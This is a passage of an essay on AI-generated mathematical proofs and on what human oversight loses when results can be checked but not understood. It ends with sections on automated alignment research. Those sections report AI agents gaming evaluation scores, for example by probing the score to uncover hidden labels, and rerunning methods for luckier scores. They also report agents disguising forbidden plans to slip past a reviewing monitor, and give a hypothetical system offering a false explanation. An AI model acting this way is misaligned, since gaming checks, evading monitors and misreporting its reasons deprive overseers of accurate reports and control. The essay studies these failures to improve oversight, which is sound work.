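But people can also build on a theorem by adapting the method used to prove it. Six weeks after the release, the Riemann proof showed that no zeros have a real part above 1/2, which is much stronger than 7/8. It also covers the related functions in the October paper. Anyone who had only cited the October theorem can now cite the newer one instead. Anything the October paper still offers is in its method, which includes a new sieve, a tool for counting the numbers that remain after we remove multiples of certain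 primes. Only people who can explain the sieve will be able to adapt it.

Tao's rule would have kept the paper out of journals until somebody could explain it, which would have given its authors a good reason to learn to explain it. People could still have read the theorem online and built on it. Mathematicians need somewhere to record that such a result is true, that nobody can explain it yet, and which other results depend on it. De Toffoli and Duede's refusal to call it a proof would make that record harder to write.

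### Who does the explaining?

Someone still has to turn such results into mathematics that people know, and the profession has given them little reason to. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) gives an example. Bessis had left academia and founded a start-up when, while preparing a conference talk, he thought of what he considers his best theorem. He had no time to write a proof, so he announced the result in a remark on the last slide and hoped that a young mathematician would work it out properly. He now thinks this was stupid, because claiming the theorem had removed the incentive for anyone else to write it up.

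AI companies can now do the same to hundreds of theorems in a day. A doctoral student who spends a year making one of the October proofs readable will have done useful work, but will have no first proof to show a hiring committee that looks for one.

Like Thurston, Bessis argues that the product of mathematics is understanding, and that theorems have only been the part people reward. He again uses his own work as evidence. In one paper, which he never submitted to a journal, he introduced definitions that made a general theorem easy to prove. He then used one of those definitions to solve a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation. He believes he was a much better mathematician when he wrote the definitions than when he solved the conjecture.

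That is one person's judgement of his own papers, and solving the conjecture was presumably good evidence that the definitions were worth having. Mathematicians used theorems as a measure partly because theorems are hard to fake. Explanations are easier to fake, especially now that AI can draft hundreds of pages of them, so departments that reward exposition will also need to check whether the author understands it. Tao's talk could serve as that check too.

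In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss what should change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that the profession stop placing primary value on the first proof of a result, particularly when AI can produce one with little work. It also recommends that hiring and promotion committees count turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics as an important contribution.

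One of its smaller suggestions may have more effect. Papers that use a result should cite whichever references will help the reader most, rather than automatically citing the first proof. Committees already look at citations, so this would give our doctoral student some credit even in a department that never rewrites its rules.

### What journals and registries have changed

Gamburd observes that publishing a paper used to announce a result, identify who had contributed, and show that somebody understood it. The clearest attempt to separate these three functions comes from AGMAI, an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study. It formed after OpenAI had approached some of its nine members, who accept no payment for the work. They include Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' letter, and Gowers, who explained his refusal in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers,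 2026).

A week before the October release, the group published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a result should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands the result yet, the AI company should deposit it in a repository, with the most readable write-up its models can produce, and help pay for people to work on it. AGMAI insists that companies should not direct that work.

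OpenAI says it drew on this advice, but it followed only part of it:

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations |
| The prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Published these for ten results |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete ones for about 42% |
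| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems attempted |
| Funding for human understanding | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The company says it is still looking at community-run repositories and promises better exposition in future releases. AGMAI's members wanted a more drastic change and asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

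New venues for results are also appearing. Tao lists Palomar, a registry of formalized proofs, and *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed video journal for research talks. The journal comes closest to his own rule because an author has to appear and explain the result.

Established journals seem to have focused on disclosure. The Leiden Declaration notes that many already have guidelines on reporting the use of AI tools. Readers can learn from a disclosure that AI helped with a proof, but not whether the authors could explain the proof without AI. The Harvard summit asked authors to understand their papers in detail and take responsibility for them, even when a proof assistant has checked the work, but left the question of how journals should change to a later meeting.

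## What does human oversight lose when people can check but not understand?

A mathematician can cite an unexplained theorem and leave the explanation for later. Someone deciding whether to run a timetable, install a program or release an AI model usually needs the explanation first, because the decision depends on more than whether a result is correct.

Suppose an AI system writes the timetable for a small railway with 12 trains and a lot of single track. The specification requires that no two trains be on the same section of track at the same minute. The AI's timetable keeps every train at its own platform all day. A program compares all 66 pairs of trains for each of the 1,140 minutes between 5 a.m. and midnight, and confirms that the timetable never causes a collision.

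The timetable really is safe from collisions, so there is nothing wrong with the check. But the railway's manager has five decisions to make, and the check has settled only one:

| Decision | For the timetable | What a check can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output meet its specification? | Are two trains ever on one section at once? | Settle it |
| Is the specification right? | Is avoiding collisions all we want? | Not settle it |
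| What else does the output do? | Does anyone get to work? | Look for effects that somebody has named |
| Will it hold when conditions change? | What if a train runs late or a platform floods? | Test changes that somebody has described |
| What should we ask for next? | More trains, or a second track? | Compare options that somebody has listed |

Checks can help a lot in the last three rows once somebody has asked the right question. If the manager asks how many passengers arrive, a program can count them and show that none do. If the manager asks about delays, a program can test every delay of up to an hour for every train. But testing delays won't show what happens in a flood.

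Suppose the railway later gets a timetable that works. Someone who understands it knows that most trains spend their time waiting for one stretch of single track, and will suggest building a passing place there. They would have no reason to look at that stretch if they knew only that the timetable had passed its check.

### "Then write a better specification"

Correcting a bad specification can still leave out requirements that matter to passengers. If we require every train to reach the end of its line, the system might produce a timetable in which trains never stop at stations, since stopping takes up track. If we then require stops, the last train from the hospital might leave ten minutes before the late shift ends.

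Each repair works, and people do write specifications this way. But each one depends on somebody noticing what is wrong with the timetable. Parked trains are easy to spot, but in a national timetable with thousands of trains, hardly anyone would notice that one village had lost its only school train. To know what to add to the specification, people have to know both what the railway is for and what the timetable does.

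The railway could also run the timetable and wait for complaints. That is a reasonable way to find missing requirements when complaints come quickly and the mistakes do little harm.

A reader replying to the LessWrong post *Automated alignment is harder than you think* recalls that aircraft were flying into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. According to this reader, ideas such as mode confusion, in which pilots lose track of what the autopilot is set to do, had to come from researchers outside engineering who studied how people use machines. Until someone had the idea of mode confusion, nobody could have added a requirement about it.

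Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that better tools can't remove this problem. Before a machine can prove that a specification matches what people meant, somebody has to write what they meant in exact symbols. Then the same question arises about whether those symbols match what people meant, and so on. The chain ends only when somebody judges, without proof, that the symbols are right. The philosopher James Fetzer made much the same argument about computer programs in 1988.

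Kallel and El Louadi show that no proof can settle whether a specification is right, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that a human must make the final judgement. A language model trained on many texts about railways can also make an unproved judgement, as a person does, and might well be the first to raise the question about the hospital.

### Twenty lines about the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis is a real case of the same problem. Several kernels accepted the proof, but people had to confirm that it proves the theorem mathematicians care about. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of formal statement, or 24 with the list of axioms. In words, the main line states that any complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even number such as −2 or −4.

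Lean expresses the condition about even numbers like this:

`¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`

This clause means that no natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on) makes s equal to −2(n + 1). Without it, the theorem would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 but the real part of −2 is not 1/2.

Leaving the clause out would be a fairly safe mistake, since a kernel would reject every attempted proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If somebody types ℂ, the complex numbers, instead of ℕ, the natural numbers, every s has the form −2(n + 1), because we can take n = −s/2 − 1. The clause then excludes every number, so the theorem no longer covers any zeros, and a kernel would accept a proof a few lines long. To see that this one-character change matters, a reader has to know which zeros the hypothesis is meant to leave out.

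As Artificial Wasteland retells the story, David Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis lacked the condition that s is not 1, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the trouble there. ζ has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an artificial one. Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe their construction of this version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). If the artificial value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false whether or not the hypothesis is true. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference, but someone had to understand the problem to know that the value needed checking.

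The twenty lines also depend on definitions elsewhere in Mathlib, which, as Maier notes, people read by hand. Even identical text can depend on different definitions in the original proof and the shortened one, because they use different versions of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions agreed but some lower ones didn't. Nobody has formally checked that the two versions are equivalent, though it would be surprising if this mattered.

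Sometimes it is right not to write a formal statement. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* deliberately leaves out the version for other number systems. Mathlib defines those zeta functions as plain infinite sums, and where a sum doesn't settle on a value, Lean returns 0 as a placeholder. The obvious formal statement would count these placeholders as zeros of the function.

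Readers do catch bad statements. In a January discussion on Lean Zulip (2026), Tomas Skrivan was curious about a formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem that somebody was relying on. He remembered the collection it came from as mostly AI-generated, looked at the code, and thought the statement was wrong.

Fortunately, experts had written and vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before there was a proof. Kallel and El Louadi measured OpenAI's August release of ten results and found that the proofs take up 379 times as much space as the statements. The statement files still take work to check, because they introduce 218 definitions of their own, and a specialist has to compare each with its usual meaning. The release's own records list it as "agent-reviewed".

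One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. Within a day, someone objected that the groups in the proof lacked a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI disagreed, and some people asked language models who was right. By late August, no specialist had publicly settled the matter.

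Kallel and El Louadi treat this as a dispute that a check can't resolve, but they also say that the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already confirmed that the groups have the property, and people only need to read the other definitions in the 223-line file. The argument may have lasted partly because people weren't clear about what the check had confirmed.

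Someone who reads a proof line by line also learns whether its statement makes sense, because they can't follow the argument without knowing what it is about. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) points out that an exact checker confirms a result without giving people this added understanding. Kallel and El Louadi therefore propose making it a separate job to read the statement, assigned to a named expert who gets credit and, where possible, pay.

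### The case for doing without

People routinely rely on things they don't understand. Programmers almost never read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, and patients take pills on a doctor's advice. Insisting on understanding would also take a lot of time. In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) estimate that one mathematician would need centuries to read every step of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, even at a thousand steps an hour.

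Human reading time is also expensive compared with AI labor. In the project described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents did research for about $4 an hour, while human researchers earned $150. An hour of a person's reading cost about as much as 37 hours of an agent's work. The agents produced 1,601 methods, so having a person spend an hour reading each one would have cost about $240,000.

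That is a good argument against trying to understand everything, but people only need to understand what they will rely on. Most of those 1,601 methods were intermediate steps toward a few good ones.

Yu and Jia also describe an "accelerationist", who would let machines lead and points out that people used Newton's calculus for more than a century before anyone made it rigorous. The example supports the opposite conclusion, because Newton's successors had ideas they could explain and apply to new problems but lacked a way to be sure of them. A verified proof that nobody understands gives people certainty without ideas they can use in this way.

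Compilers are a better example. As with GPS, somebody understands how they work, and the same compiler handles so many programs that a serious fault soon shows up. Hardware is similar. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely traced inconsistent results in a calculation with prime numbers to Intel's Pentium chip, which got some divisions wrong. He could do that because he knew what the results should look like.

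So people don't need to understand something if they use it often, under similar conditions, and find out quickly and with little harm when it fails. A new timetable on a small railway mostly fits this description.

### When the failure comes late

Checking alone works much less well for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. AI systems now do some of this research. If they report that a new training method makes the next model safe, a company has to decide whether to rely on that result. If the result is wrong, the company may not find out until the model is in use.

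In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. We can judge a physics textbook by reading it or by knowing who wrote it and how. We usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do honest work, but Carlsmith notes that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system. If so, we depend more on our ability to judge the work itself.

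How well people can evaluate research depends on the kind of research. Some improves a score, and some resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a decent record of evaluating. Carlsmith worries most about what he calls conceptual research, such as working out which dangers to look for, because people have only thought and argument to rely on. He is cautiously optimistic overall, because automated experiments could help us develop better ways to evaluate the rest. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he also agrees that companies will pay to make AI good at conceptual thinking, since ordinary science needs it.

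Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. In ordinary science, researchers correct mistakes by trying again, but a wrong assessment of a powerful model could lead a company to release it before anyone finds the mistake.

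In one of their examples, a research agent writes a test of whether a model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) and names the file `scheming_test.py`. The code runs perfectly, but the test works only if the model doesn't realize it is being tested, and the file name could give this away. A reviewer who knows why that condition matters has a chance of noticing the problem.

Checking results one at a time can also miss mistakes in how they fit together. Suppose ten studies each find that a new model isn't scheming, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false. If all ten conclusions are wrong when the theory is false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. We could check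 every study and find nothing wrong. To see the problem, somebody has to know what each study depends on.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Carlsmith is optimistic mainly about experiments, and he accepts that combining the results of many experiments into one judgement of risk is partly conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues worry mostly about that step.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

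The researchers then tried the agents' two best methods on other material. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code. When they tried one of the agents' top methods on a production model, it brought no measurable improvement, apparently because the signal it needed was too weak there.

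The method's score on the original task did not indicate that this would happen. Someone who knew what the method depended on could have asked how good the untrained guesses were before spending money on training. But the researchers worked out the explanation afterwards, so we don't know whether they would have predicted the failure.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right. They also worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, but could recognize them because they could still follow what the agents were doing. The researchers expect this to get harder if training rewards only results, and suggest also training the agents to make their work easy for people to follow.

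Chen and colleagues' later study shows how much agents can achieve with good tests. Their agents worked on ten known problems, such as models agreeing with a user's false beliefs. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On all seven problems for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, although the researchers had no chance to revise theirs. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help.

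People may not need to understand much, then, to make progress on known problems with good measures. But people chose the ten problems and the tests. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure nobody has thought of has no test, so the agents have nothing to improve. They also warn that some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days. *Agenda reflection* adds that handing research over to AI may seem fine at first, so people could easily become complacent.

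### Could a model understand on our behalf?

If people don't have time to understand the work, perhaps a model they trust could do it for them. People already delegate some of the reading to AI. In August, Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was about 13 million lines long. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard asked an AI agent to pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, in case something had made Lean accept an invalid proof. The agent returned about 100 lines, few enough for a person to look through.

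This kind of help is valuable even if the agent is imperfect, because a person can confirm that the lines it found are harmless, and other tools can search for the ones it missed. Anthropic reports that Claude's agents also wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's work, while people wrote only the one-line goal. A poor intermediate statement couldn't make the final theorem false, because the kernel checked everything that led to it.

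Understanding research is harder to hand over, because research has no kernel to check it. Chen and colleagues came close to trying this. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, the reasons for it and the data it would use. Another model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way or if the paper left out something a reader would need. The paper couldn't change once the results came in, so the agent couldn't invent a better explanation afterwards.

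A later search for cheating, which included the agents' written reasoning, found it in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In most of these, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewing model by disguising it. One agent wanted training examples that imitated a test, and reasoned that it could defend them as a "generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. None of the disguised methods ranked near the top.

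These numbers are reassuring, but they count only the cheating that the monitor found. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents weren't trying very hard to escape notice. Some of the agents had written their intentions down. The reviewer was also the same model as the researchers, Claude Opus 4.8. Bowkis and colleagues warn that models with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy may overlook whatever the first one overlooked.

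Bowkis and colleagues suggest another form of delegation, in which an AI system would replace a huge body of research with a few new studies, chosen to teach as much as possible. A separate model would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies. If it succeeded, people would have much less to read. But if the original studies shared a false assumption, the new ones would share it too, and the model would still predict the original conclusions well. People would still have to spot the assumption, although that should be easier in a few studies than in a large body of research.

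*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that people need the idea of understanding to judge whether a model understands well enough to trust. A doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case, for example, has to decide how far to trust its answer. That decision depends on the particular model and answer, not on whether AI in general can understand.

One way to find out would be to ask for predictions. Before anyone tried the agents' second-best method on code, people could have asked a model to predict whether it would work there and explain why. If the model got many such predictions right, people would have some reason to trust its answers to questions that can't be checked until later. They would have less reason if those questions were very different from the ones already checked. Carlsmith sees this difficulty in judging a system by how it performs where we can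 evaluate it.

A model that passed this test could take over much of the railway manager's work. It could point out that the trains never move, ask about the hospital and suggest where to build a passing place. It could also recommend whether to spend the money on the passing place or a night train, but the answer depends on what the townspeople want. A manager who can't follow the reasons for a recommendation can only accept or refuse it, and can't tell whether the model has misunderstood the townspeople.

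### When the explanation is wrong

A convincing explanation that doesn't give the real reason can be worse than none. Suppose the railway's new timetable makes the 8:14 wait four minutes outside the town. The planning system added the wait because two trains accelerating together on that stretch could overload the power supply. When the manager asks why the train waits, the system answers that passengers need time to change from the bus, which sounds sensible because the bus does exist.

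A year later the bus company cancels the route, so the manager removes the wait. The program checks the new timetable and finds no collisions. The trains run without trouble all summer, but the power fails on the first freezing morning, when both trains have their heating on.

Without an explanation, the manager would have known that they didn't understand the wait and might have left it alone or asked an engineer. The false explanation did harm because it gave the manager a wrong idea of when the wait would stop being necessary. It affected decisions about what to do next and how to respond to changed conditions, which the collision check doesn't cover.

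This can happen without anyone intending it, because a system that learns from people's approval can learn to give reasons that people like. Training a model to write for a weaker verifier may help people spot a faulty step, but this explanation had none. Yu and Jia propose that every machine proof should come with a version that is short enough for the time the reader has and close enough to the original in meaning. They admit there is no standard way to measure how close it is.

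People can still test an explanation by asking what would follow if it were true. If the wait is only for the bus, removing the wait on a day with no bus should do no harm. The manager could have asked for a simulation of that day that included the power supply and the tracks, or asked an engineer what else happens on that stretch at 8:14. Either would have taken less time than understanding the whole timetable.
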